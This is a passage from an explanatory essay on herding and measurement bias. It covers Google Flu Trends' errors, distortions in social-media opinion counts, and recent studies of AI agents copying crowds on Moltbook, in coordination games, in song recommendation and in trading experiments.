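The engineers warned of this risk from the start. But their estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's regional figures over 42 weeks of data that they had not used to fit the model. Helbing and Balietti cited the system as a success in their 2010 paper, which also warned about herding.

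### Too low in 2009, too high in 2013

By then, the system had missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the system's estimates with ten seasons of official data. In spring 2009, the estimates picked up only about 3% of the extra flu-like illness that doctors reported nationally.

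Even so, the estimates and the official figures rose and fell closely together that spring, with an R² of 0.91. Correlation measures whether two series have the same shape and ignores their size. If the true figures for three weeks are 1, 2 and 4 and the estimates are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the correlation is perfect even though each estimate is a hundredth of the true figure.

Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 using data from the start of the pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, 2011). The new version tracked the autumn wave well at the national level, but later overestimated flu, whereas the original had underestimated it. For the week of 13 January 2013, it estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC reported 4.52%, according to an account of the failure by Google's own engineers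 (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, *Google Disease Trends*, 2013). Before that season, the largest national error had been 1.13 percentage points.

The errors had started earlier, however. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) points out that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the first week of 2012, the estimate was 65% above the CDC's figure. This attracted less notice because flu levels were low, so the gap was only about one percentage point.

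### Three explanations for the overestimates

Copeland and colleagues first hypothesized that heavy news coverage had made worried people search, then stated this as their conclusion. They had some evidence, since searches for one of the model's queries rose immediately when *The New York Times* printed it in 2008. The system was designed to discard sudden spikes, because spikes caused by news usually lasted three to seven days, but it had no protection against a surge that lasted all season.

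Lazer and colleagues call the evidence "tenuous". Google's chart of news coverage and errors seems to omit coverage before 2010, including the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic, when the model did fairly well. Heavy coverage in 2012–13 also does not explain the large relative errors of the previous season.

The 2009 model's success during the bird flu scare and the first months of the pandemic is weak evidence that it stays accurate during scares, because Google had fitted it to data that included those periods. Autumn 2009 is a fairer test, and the model passed it nationally. News coverage probably did raise the estimates in early 2013, but Google didn't publish a measurement of how much.

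Lazer and colleagues think that changes to Google's search engine were at least partly responsible for Google Flu Trends' overestimates of flu. Google reported in June 2011 that it had started suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Someone with a cold might search for "cough", see flu mentioned, and then search for how to tell a cold from flu. One mild illness would produce several searches, some of them about flu. Such suggestions are also a kind of popularity signal, since they usually come from what other people have searched for.

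The timing fits, and searches for flu treatments and for the difference between colds and flu followed the model's errors closely. But this is only a correlation. A direct test would be to hide the suggestions from a random group of users and compare their searches with everyone else's.

A model is overfitted when it matches coincidences in past data that don't recur. Google tested 50 million queries against 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match by chance. "High school basketball" ranked among the top 100 because the basketball season falls in winter, as flu does. It wasn't among the final 45 queries, but less obvious coincidences may have been. A model that partly detected winter would also be likely to miss a spring outbreak, as Google's did. But overfitting alone doesn't explain why the model's later errors were nearly always overestimates.

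Copeland and colleagues also reran the worst week with other versions of the model:

| Version | Estimate for the week of 13 January 2013 |
|---|---|
| Model in use | 10.56% |
| Same model, refitted to data from 2003 to 2012 | 8.21% |
| Elastic net, which gives each query its own weight and shrinks the less useful ones | 5.82% |
| CDC's figure | 4.52% |

Refitting the model removed about two-fifths of the excess, and the elastic net removed almost four-fifths. The model was evidently out of date and too simple. This doesn't rule out the other two explanations, because the elastic net may have worked by giving less weight to queries that were popular with worried readers or that Google had begun to suggest. Also, the engineers chose these methods after they knew what had gone wrong.

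It is well established that the estimates were too high and that a better-fitted model would have been much more accurate. How much each cause contributed to the error is still conjecture. Olson and colleagues note that outsiders could hardly investigate, because Google never disclosed the full list of queries.

### Correcting searches with official figures

Because the errors were persistent, an analyst could correct them without knowing their cause. For example, if the CDC's latest report showed that the true figure two weeks ago was 4%, and the model had estimated 6%, the analyst could reduce this week's estimate of 7.5% by the same third, to 5%.

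Lazer and colleagues tested a more careful version of this correction on the 2013–14 season, after Google had revised its model again. The revised model's average error was 0.21 percentage points. A forecast based on old CDC figures and the time of year did about as well, at 0.23. Combining the two sources and correcting for recent errors cut the average error to 0.085. Thirty weeks of national data were too few to rule out chance, but the improvement was statistically significant across the ten regions.

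For the 2014–15 flu season, Google adopted a model that learned continuously from official data. It then closed the public site and offered its data to research institutions instead, according to *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015).

*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) partly defends the system. Correcting its estimates with the previous three weeks of official data reduced their squared error by 44% overall. For the 2012–13 season, when the system performed very badly, the reduction was 80% according to the abstract, or 89% according to the paper's table. Adding the corrected estimates to forecasts of the next one to four weeks reduced the forecasts' squared error by about 20%.

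They also conclude that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures, which the agency revises as late reports arrive. Their tables don't seem to support this, because the first figures had a smaller squared error in four of the five seasons. The search-based estimates were, however, more accurate than a forecast made from official data alone, and they were available about a week before the CDC's first figures.

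### Illness or news?

Researchers have since compared searches with both recorded disease and media coverage. Tizzoni and colleagues found that searches during the 2016 Zika epidemic followed the disease poorly and that media attention was an important reason (cited in Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues, *Learning from pandemics*, 2026).

*Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (Velichko and Mahmoud, 2026) reviews studies in which searches for loss of smell, a distinctive symptom of COVID-19, rose one to three weeks before reported cases. In other studies, the searches rose at the same time as cases or later, especially once the news had made the symptom widely known. People who lose their sense of smell may search before they get a test, while people who read about rising cases may search to find out what symptoms to watch for. The same query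 can therefore give early warning of cases in one month and reflect news coverage in another.

Mesquita and colleagues tried to separate searches prompted by illness from those prompted by anxiety during pandemics, when both illness and anxiety are at their highest. They grouped search terms whose popularity rose and fell together, then built models from individual groups. In principle, a term that surges with the first headlines should fall into a different group from one that rises with each wave of infections. For both flu and COVID-19, models based on a selected group of terms were more accurate and more stable than models based on all of them.

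The flu result is stronger because the researchers grouped the flu terms using the 2009 pandemic and tested the models on later seasons. For COVID-19, they grouped the terms using the same three years they tested the models on, so the groups reflected search patterns that a forecaster at the time couldn't have seen.

### Search data in 2025 and 2026

Search data can still make a forecast worse. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, forecast flu hospitalizations in the United States with and without data from Google Trends, Google's public record of search interest. Forecasts that included the raw search data were less accurate than those based on past hospitalizations alone. After cleaning, the same data improved accuracy by 58% nationally and 24% at the state level.

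Much of the problem lies in how Google produces the figures. To protect privacy, it reports a zero when too few people search for a term. It also draws a new random sample of searches each day, so a term's history varies slightly with the day an analyst downloads it. Google sometimes changes its methods too. In early 2024, the number of zeros in Djorno and colleagues' data rose by 40%. For "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the proportion of zeros doubled between February and April, which an analyst might have mistaken for a fall in colds.

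To clean the data, the researchers combined similar terms so that fewer fell below the privacy threshold, smoothed out random jumps without using later data, and removed long-term trends. These steps deal with noise and with changes in Google's methods, but they don't separate searches by people who are sick from searches by people who are worried.

The gains from adding searches to official data also vary by query. Velichko and Mahmoud trained pairs of models to forecast COVID-19 figures up to 14 days ahead. In each pair, one model used only the figure's past values, and the other also used searches. Adding searches for "loss of smell" reduced the error in forecasts of reported cases by about 10% on average. Adding searches for "covid test" made forecasts of the share of positive tests less accurate on average, perhaps because people look for tests for many reasons, such as travel or work.

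*Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends* (2025) notes that Brazilian systems for monitoring dengue, a disease spread by mosquitoes, have not widely used search data.

### Counting posts as opinions

Flu researchers can check their estimates against doctors' reports every week. Analysts who use social media to measure public opinion usually have only occasional polls and elections to check against, and attempts to forecast elections from tweets have a poor record.

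One reason is that an election counts each voter once, whereas a tally of posts counts people as often as they post. On most platforms, a small minority of users write most of the posts. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a proposed law. A hundred of them write 81 posts each and the other 900 write one each, so a tenth of the users produce 90% of the 9,000 posts. Suppose also that 70% of the frequent posters support the law, but only 40% of the others do:

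- **Share of users who support it:** 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43%
- **Share of posts that support it:** 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%

The law appears to have a large majority when most of these people oppose it. The sample is also much smaller than it looks. When some people count more than others, the effective sample size is:

**effective sample size = (total posts)² / sum of each user's posts squared**

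If 100 users post 81 times each and another 900 post once each, the effective sample size is 9,000² / (100 × 81² + 900 × 1²), or about 123. The 9,000 posts are as informative as one post each from about 123 people, even if no user has influenced another.

Readers can make the same mistake as the analyst. Someone who scrolls through these posts sees two in favour for every one against, and may conclude that most people support the law. If opponents then keep quiet, the next count will be even more lopsided, although nobody has changed their mind.

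Successful forecasts may also be less impressive than they seem. An analyst can count tweets, users, likes or positive words, over a day or a month. Suppose 20 such methods are no better than tossing a coin and their results are independent. The chance that at least one of them picks all five winners in five two-way races is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47%. Choosing the best method after the elections is like searching 50 million queries for the ones that match, on a smaller scale. A fair test would fix the method beforehand and compare it with a simple rule, such as always predicting that the incumbent will win.

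### Fake activity that recruits real people

Trending lists typically favour topics whose mentions are rising quickly, so it takes few posts to push an obscure topic onto them. A topic with 20 posts an hour needs 180 more an hour to grow tenfold, while one with 20,000 needs 180,000 more. Once the topic is on the list, real users see it and add posts of their own.

Glenski and Weninger's Reddit experiment showed that even one planted upvote can lead other users to add real ones. The researchers hadn't bought that vote, but other users couldn't have distinguished it from a bought one.

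Deleting fake activity afterwards doesn't undo its effect. If 100 fake posts put a topic on a trending list and 5,000 real people then write about it, removing the fakes leaves 98% of the posts. The remaining posts are genuine, but there are more of them than there would have been if the fakes hadn't made the topic trend.

The effect can spread to other data. Campaigns and companies know that journalists watch social media, so they try to make their candidates and products trend. A news story about the trend then prompts searches by people who never saw the original posts. An analyst who finds that posts, articles and searches all rose in the same week may mistake them for three independent signs of public interest.

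### What better text classification can fix

Analysts once judged opinions in posts largely by counting positive and negative words, which works badly for sarcasm. Many now use a large language model to label each post as for, against or neutral. This can correct errors such as counting "Great, another tax" as praise.

It can also help to separate illness from worry. *Twitter improves influenza forecasting* (Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski, 2014) used programs that classified tweets by their content and were not fitted to past flu figures. The Brazilian dengue paper describes an earlier project that filtered tweets for signs of actual cases and found that the number of these tweets closely followed official dengue figures. A tweet that says "I've been in bed with a fever since Monday" is clearly different from one that says "This flu story is terrifying", but a sick person and a worried one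 may both search for "flu symptoms", and no classifier can tell them apart from those words alone.

Classification also doesn't change who posts or how often, and a more accurate classifier can make an estimate of public opinion worse. In the example of the proposed law, a classifier that labels 80% of posts on each side correctly would give an estimate of 0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 33%, or about 60% support. A perfect classifier would give 67%, which is further from the true figure of 43%. The less accurate classifier gets closer because its mistakes happen to cancel part of the error from frequent posters.

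Counting each user once would give the right answer for the 1,000 people who posted. To learn what everyone else thinks, the analyst would still have to ask some of them, for example in a survey that doesn't depend on who chooses to post.

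## AI agents that follow crowds and AI systems that read them

AI agents now run some of the accounts that post, vote and buy online. These programs usually use a large language model and act without a person approving each step. An agent can follow earlier choices as people do, and its vote or purchase then adds to the count that others see. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether agents follow a crowd more readily than people do, largely because each experiment gave the agents different information to base their choices on.

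### A Reddit for AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, works like Reddit, but its members are AI agents. They write posts, comment and vote, and the site can rank posts by score. Each agent has a human owner who gives it instructions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* covers the 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments that about 185,000 active agents wrote in the site's first eight months.

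Attention on Moltbook was very uneven. Posts with at least 100 comments made up 0.5% of all posts but received about 62% of the comments. Spam inflates this figure, because automated accounts flooded 0.8% of posts with about half of all the comments collected. Even with those posts excluded, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found that a few discussions were far longer than the rest, though very long ones were somewhat rarer than on Reddit.

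The paper describes attention as fading roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is a post's age. It measures the percentage by which a post's comments grow every half hour. With the fitted exponent of −1.23, this percentage at ten hours is about a seventeenth of what it was at one hour. Under an exact 1/t rule, it would be a tenth.

Votes differed more clearly from those on human sites:

**average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79**

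On Reddit, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments (the exponent is about 1), so a discussion with 100 times as many comments has about 100 times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, such a discussion has only about 38 times as many upvotes, so an analyst who measured approval by the length of a discussion would overrate long discussions there.

The researchers tested four explanations for the gap and rejected them all:

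- **Downvotes.** Long discussions might attract more disapproval, but only 0.3% of votes were downvotes.
- **The author's standing.** Authors with more followers or a higher reputation got more upvotes, but allowing for this hardly changed the effect of a discussion's length.
- **Timing.** Votes might stop before comments do. After one day, however, posts already had 99% of the upvotes and 98% of the comments they would have after three.
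- **Arguments.** Disputes might produce replies without approval, but upvotes lagged at least as much in friendly discussions.

Repeat comments are another possible explanation. An agent can comment on a post many times but presumably upvote it only once, so if long discussions contain more repeat comments, comments will outgrow upvotes even when every participant approves of the post.

The paper attributes Moltbook's patterns to agents that follow majorities and popular content. It didn't test this on the site, where a feed that ranks posts by score could produce very uneven counts through exposure alone.

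### Who is behind the accounts

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. If each owner's agents voted alike, 1.5 million votes would represent at most 17,000 independent ones. Only about 12% of the registered agents posted or commented during the eight months.

It is also unclear how often the owners stepped in. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out from the timing of each agent's posts. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li measured regularity with the **coefficient of variation**, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. It is 0 for an agent that posts exactly every four hours and rises as the gaps become less regular.

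Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts in two weeks, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human influence, and the rest fell in between.

These percentages are rough. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only a quarter of those times, at random, has a coefficient of 0.87, so it falls into the unclear group even if its owner never intervenes. Conversely, an owner could schedule promotional posts at regular times. Li's best evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 88% had irregular rhythms, well above the overall share. This links irregular posting to attentive owners, but it doesn't show that the owners dictated the posts.

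Li also traced six widely reported episodes, such as the agents' apparent founding of a religion, and found that none started with a clearly autonomous agent. Journalists who interpreted these episodes as crowd behaviour among machines may have been watching agents respond to people.

Bulk posting can distort the data even more. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's sample. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, collected just over a million posts from the site's first month and found that 57% were nearly identical messages for creating or trading a digital token. On 9 February, 356,389 of these messages made up 96% of the day's posts. A chart of the site's activity or of the similarity between posts would appear to show herding that day, but the messages came from a token scheme with a fixed format. Agents elsewhere on the site complained about them.

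Feng and colleagues also report that agents post more after a success. They calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted post. Among the more popular agents, this share was typically over half. But Moltbook had far more active agents during its launch than later, so early posts had a larger audience. An agent's most upvoted post would therefore tend to come early, before most of its other posts, even if upvotes had no effect on its behaviour.

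### Copying whatever is in view

Moltbook's public data don't record what an agent saw before it acted. Better records exist for a public wiki that AI agents used to help one another with a timed test. An agent there could see only the page it was editing and a list of the latest edits. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) therefore reconstructs what was in view each time one of 1,201 accounts wrote something.

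When an agent added to a page that was new to it, its chance of choosing a given page was close to that page's share of the last 100 edits, so a page with 20 of those edits had about a one-in-five chance. Visible pages are usually popular too, so the researchers separated the two effects. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, one with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as one with a single recent edit. Having 50 past authors instead of a few did not make a page more likely to attract newcomers when the pages were about equally visible.

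The researchers then simulated agents that start a new page 26% of the time and otherwise pick a random line from the last 100 edits. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki. A few pages became crowded, even though no simulated agent preferred popular pages, because each edit put its page back at the top of the list. The same could be true of Moltbook.

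Some agents may have chosen the same page without responding to each other. Agents with the same task often arrived at about the same time and needed the same page, and their edits also kept that page near the top of the list.

The agents' wording is better evidence of copying. Some agents called the fourth round of the test "R4" and others "#4", and newcomers used each label roughly in proportion to its share on the page. When a page contained only "#4", 5% still wrote "R4". Agents copied less when they had habits of their own. On pages that had only the lower-case "confirmed", 14% wrote "CONFIRMED". When the page and the latest edits favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time. An early writer could therefore set the wording for later ones, especially for terms invented on the wiki.

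### Groups with no right answer

In experiments, researchers can control what agents see. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z". They repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it would support. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024.

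For nearly all the models, the answers fitted one formula:

**chance of choosing k = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]**

Here *m* is the share of the group that supports k minus the share that supports z, and β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% support k and 40% support z, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent chooses k 60% of the time, which matches the existing split. If β is 3, it chooses k 77% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. The group reaches full agreement in a reasonable time only if β is at least half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

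In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Most models followed the majority less closely as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

The more capable models thus followed the crowd more, but they had no reason not to, since neither opinion was better. This was not an information cascade, because the agents had no private signals to ignore.

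*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that larger groups became more predictable. In their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember only their last five meetings and never see the whole group. The researchers used four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

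With the words "White" and "African", a GPT-4o agent had no preference at the start. Groups nevertheless tended to settle on "African", and more reliably as they grew:

| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group. In larger groups, chance averages out, so the outcome depends on any slight bias in how agents respond to their past meetings. This bias can even reverse their initial preference. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

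The two studies don't contradict each other, because their setups differed. De Marzo and colleagues showed agents the whole group and randomly swapped the names of the opinions to cancel any preference for one name. Flint and colleagues showed each agent one partner at a time, rewarded matching choices, and chose words on which language models were likely to be biased. Their results mean that if a large simulation gives the same answer on every run, an analyst can rule out luck, but the answer may still be due to the models' bias.

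An agent's first choice is therefore a poor guide to what a group will do, but its full range of responses can predict the group's behavior well. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible recent history, and simulations based on those probabilities closely matched groups of real agents.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about sharing cascades, which it calls information cascades. In its simulated networks, each agent learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post, then decided whether to share it. Measurements of a single agent predicted how far posts spread when those measurements factored in the number of accounts the agent followed and the content of the post. Forecasts based only on the proportion of an agent's contacts that had shared the post were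 inaccurate, especially in networks where some agents had far more contacts than others.

### Music Lab with language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Music Lab experiment with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend. As in the original, agents saw either no recommendation counts, running totals beside titles in random order, or a list ranked by those totals. Each model had eight separate worlds of 720 agents for each way of showing the counts.

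To measure how far the counts moved the results, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

**divergence = sum over all songs of p × ln(p / q)**

Here *p* is a song's share of recommendations when agents see the counts, and *q* is its share when they don't. If two equally appealing songs split 60–40 when agents see the counts, the divergence is 0.020. If they split 70–30, it is 0.082, so doubling the shift from an even split makes the divergence about four times as large.

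On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the original human participants when the order was random and four times when the list was ranked. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, so the shares themselves moved perhaps two or three times as far.

Averages hide large differences between models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, usually followed the counts much less than other models did. GPT-5 came close to the human figure with the ranked list, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability also tended to diverge less.

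Early leads lasted longer among the AI agents than among people. Later choices by people usually matched the songs' underlying appeal better than earlier ones, but with the ranked list, the average change among the models was close to zero. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did for all 13 models with the ranked list, and for 12 of them with the random order. This happened among people too, but only with the ranked list.

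Hashemi and colleagues caution that people heard real songs and could sample as many as they liked, while agents read lyrics and had to choose exactly four. Apart from the counts, agents had only titles to go on when choosing, so the counts were by far the most informative thing on the page. When the researchers let agents pick 12 songs, the counts had less effect.

An item's position in the list probably explains little of the agents' behaviour. When they saw no counts, most models chose about equally often from all parts of the list. People strongly favoured some positions, so part of people's apparent herding in the ranked experiment came from exposure. The divergence figures may therefore understate how differently models and people respond to the counts themselves.

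### Traders that ignored the crowd

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, found that AI agents followed the crowd less than people did. It repeats, with AI models as the traders, an experiment by Cipriani and Guarino in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader saw the price, all earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70% of the time. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, all since overtaken by newer models.

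| How the price responds to trades | Does herding ever pay? | AI decisions that fully followed the private signal | Professionals' decisions that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | No | 61% | 46% |
| Only slightly | Yes | 97% | 51% |
| Not at all | Yes | Over 99% | Not tested |

When the price doesn't respond, the game is essentially the cascade model from the app example. Once buyers outnumber sellers by two, a trader should buy even with an unfavourable signal. This was the best choice in about a third of decisions, but the agents almost never made it.

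Their explanations suggest why. In nearly two-thirds of cases, an agent valued the asset from its own signal alone, at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. In one session, a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. An agent with a bad signal bought anyway because the price was below 30. It ignored the sales, which implied that other traders also had bad signals and that the asset was probably worthless.

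Hansen and Lee call it "rational" to follow one's own signal, even in the games where herding is sometimes the better choice. In the game where the price adjusted slowly, the agents earned an average of 3.8 lire, the experiment's currency. When the researchers told the agents when herding was the best choice, the agents herded in 47% of decisions and earned 15 lire.

Such traders are still useful to observers, as people who rely too much on their own signals are, because each trade reveals what the trader knew.

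The agents were also sensitive to labels. The original experiment used white for a good signal and blue for a bad one. When the researchers used red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought on every bad signal and sold on every good one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, was unaffected.

### Why the experiments disagree

The agents knew very different things in each experiment:

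| Experiment | What an agent knew by itself | What it saw of others |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions "k" and "z" (De Marzo and colleagues) | Nothing relevant | Everyone's current opinion |
| Matching words (Flint and colleagues) | A reward for matching | Recent partners' words |
| Songs (Hashemi and colleagues) | Titles, then the lyrics of four songs | Running totals |
| Trading (Hansen and Lee) | A signal with a stated accuracy of 70% | The price and past trades |

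Agents followed others most when they had little information of their own. They may also have relied on whichever information was easiest to use. The trading agents could turn "70%" into a value with one multiplication, but had to reason about other traders to learn anything from the history. In the song experiment, using the running total was simpler than judging a song's quality.

Tests with a single peer support the first explanation. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (*Herd Behavior*, 2025) asked a model multiple-choice questions, then told it that another agent had chosen the answer the model considered second most likely. The model changed its answer 9% of the time on a set of school science questions, 51% on a harder set of factual questions, and 69% on questions about global opinion. It was most likely to switch when it was unsure of its first answer and considered the peer's answer almost as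 likely.

How the other agents' answers were presented also affected whether the model changed its own. When the prompt showed how many agents supported each answer, the model usually followed the majority. When the prompt also included their reasons, the model changed its answer more often overall, sometimes even when most of the other agents agreed with its first answer. It also changed its answer more often when the prompt listed the disagreeing agents first.

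Cho and colleagues found that following the peer made the model less accurate on factual questions, but their design made this likely because the peer's answer was always wrong when the model's first answer was right. Real peers are sometimes right when the model is wrong, and switching to their answer would then help.

To tell whether agents copy too much, an experimenter has to know how much they should copy. One task in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) makes it possible to calculate this. A model chooses between two kinds of investment using a private clue, which is right 70% of the time, and the decisions of up to three analysts, who are each right 70% of the time. If the analysts decide independently and one contradicts the clue, the two options are equally likely to be right. If two contradict it, there is a 70% chance that the clue is wrong, and if three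 do, an 84% chance. A model that switches after two such analysts contradict its clue is reasoning well, but an experimenter who only counted changed answers would record the switch as conformity.

Copying can also be frequent but unhelpful. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents searched a map for the point with the highest reward and could see each other's guesses. Language-model agents copied more often than people did, but how much an agent copied correlated only weakly with its reward (0.25), compared with close to 0.9 for two standard search programs.

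### Analysts that are copies of one model

Companies also use language models for tasks such as labelling posts or deciding on loans, and they may ask several agents to check each decision. If each agent sees the earlier answers, the agents form a queue like the one in the app example, where even a long queue did worse than three people who decided separately and then voted.

The example assumes that people make mistakes independently. Copies of one model that read the same post will often make the same mistake, even if none of them sees another's answer. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the effective sample size of 100 copies is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about two independent labels.

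Agreement among copies of a model can therefore be mistaken for a cascade. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, describes AI agents that assess applications one after another. With large models, the agents agreed over 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an error. The paper concludes that later agents copy the first agent's decision, and that larger models are more prone to this. Hashemi and colleagues, however, found that more capable models were less influenced by others. The findings may differ partly because identical large models would have agreed about most applications anyway. A company could test this by having each agent assess the same applications without seeing the others' decisions.

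The position paper's evidence on wording is harder to explain by shared judgement. Later agents rejected 23% more applications when an earlier agent described a risk with a phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" than when it described the same data neutrally. Cautious wording alone can evidently influence a decision.

Agents can also act alike because they read the same sources. Suppose 1,000 trading agents search for news about a company and all get the same five articles. If the articles wrongly report a loss, all 1,000 agents may sell, even if each ignores what the others are doing. An observer would see 1,000 matching decisions based on at most five sources, or one if the articles were all copied from one source. Hansen and Lee avoided this problem because a computer drew a separate signal for each trade, so their finding that agents rarely herd doesn't mean that real AI traders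 would act independently.

An analyst who wants independent judgements from AI systems has to vary both the models and the articles they read. Using different models would help only partly if they all read the same articles, and copies of one model would still share that model's errors even if they read different articles.

### When agents do the shopping

A shopping agent narrowing down a long list of products faces a choice like the one in the song experiment. It may see only a name, a price, a star average and perhaps a bestseller badge before it decides which pages to read. The song results suggest that many models would rely on such popularity signals at this stage, but less so if they examined more products first. The size of the effect could be quite different, though, when an agent is buying a kettle for someone who has said what they need rather than recommending a song.

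Researchers sometimes use language models as simulated customers, which is cheaper than recruiting people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested this with an experiment first run with people, in which four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product that takes time to arrive. Some know whether the product is good, so the others can learn from their choices. No model reproduced all of the human results. One reason was that some models playing informed customers didn't reliably buy the good product and refuse the bad one. This gave the uninformed customers little to learn from, so the simulation could fail to show herding even if they were willing to follow.

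Real shopping agents also change what a sales count measures. If 10,000 people ask the same agent for a kettle and it chooses the same model for most of them, the shop records thousands of purchases by different customers. A ranking program that learns from those sales will move the kettle up the page, and the next agent may treat its bestseller badge as evidence that thousands of shoppers preferred it.

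## Telling imitation apart from independent agreement

People may buy the same kettle or post the same joke without copying each other, just as they all open umbrellas when it rains. The possible causes of matching behavior are especially hard to separate among friends.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Suppose Joey jumps and his friend Ian does too. Ian might have jumped because Joey's example inspired him. Or they might be friends because they share a taste for thrills, which would lead each of them to jump anyway. Or the bridge might be collapsing, making jumping safer than staying. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Ian is copying him.

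**Homophily** is the tendency of similar people to form ties. The similarity may be something an analyst would never think to record. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured. Their injuries also cause both to change weight.

### The reflection problem

Manski (1991) named a basic difficulty in this area the **reflection problem** in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the working-paper version of a well-known 1993 article. Manski explains in *Identification problems in the social sciences and everyday life* that someone who knows nothing about optics and sees a person and their mirror image move together can't tell which one causes the other's movements, or whether something else moves both.

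Suppose the number of posts a person writes each week depends on their group's average and on their own interest in the subject:

**posts = β × group's average posts + γ × own interest**

Here β is the strength of social influence and γ is the effect of interest. Averaging both sides over the group and solving for the average gives:

**group's average posts = γ × group's average interest / (1 − β)**

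If everyone in a group has an interest of 3 and writes six posts a week, interest alone could explain the posting, with γ = 2 and β = 0. But γ = 1 and β = 0.5 fit equally well, because 0.5 × 6 + 3 is also 6. Adding more groups whose members all share the same interest doesn't help, because both versions also predict the same rate for them, such as ten posts a week when everyone's interest is 5.

The analyst can estimate β, the strength of imitation, if interest varies within groups as well as between them. Two members of the same group face the same average, so the difference in their posts per point of difference in interest is γ, the effect of a person's own interest. The same calculation between group averages gives γ / (1 − β). If an extra point of interest goes with one more post within groups and two more between groups, γ is 1 and β is 0.5.

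This calculation assumes that nothing else differs between the groups. A news story that reached only the more interested groups would also widen the gap between groups. The analyst must also know which group each person responds to, and Manski showed that this can't be learned from data on behaviour alone. On a website, that group could be a user's friends, the members of a forum, or everyone whose votes went into a score.

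### Friends who act one after another

Unlike group averages, network records list who is connected to whom and who acted first. Shalizi and Thomas proved that even this information usually isn't enough to tell imitation apart from independent agreement when friends are alike in ways the analyst can't observe.

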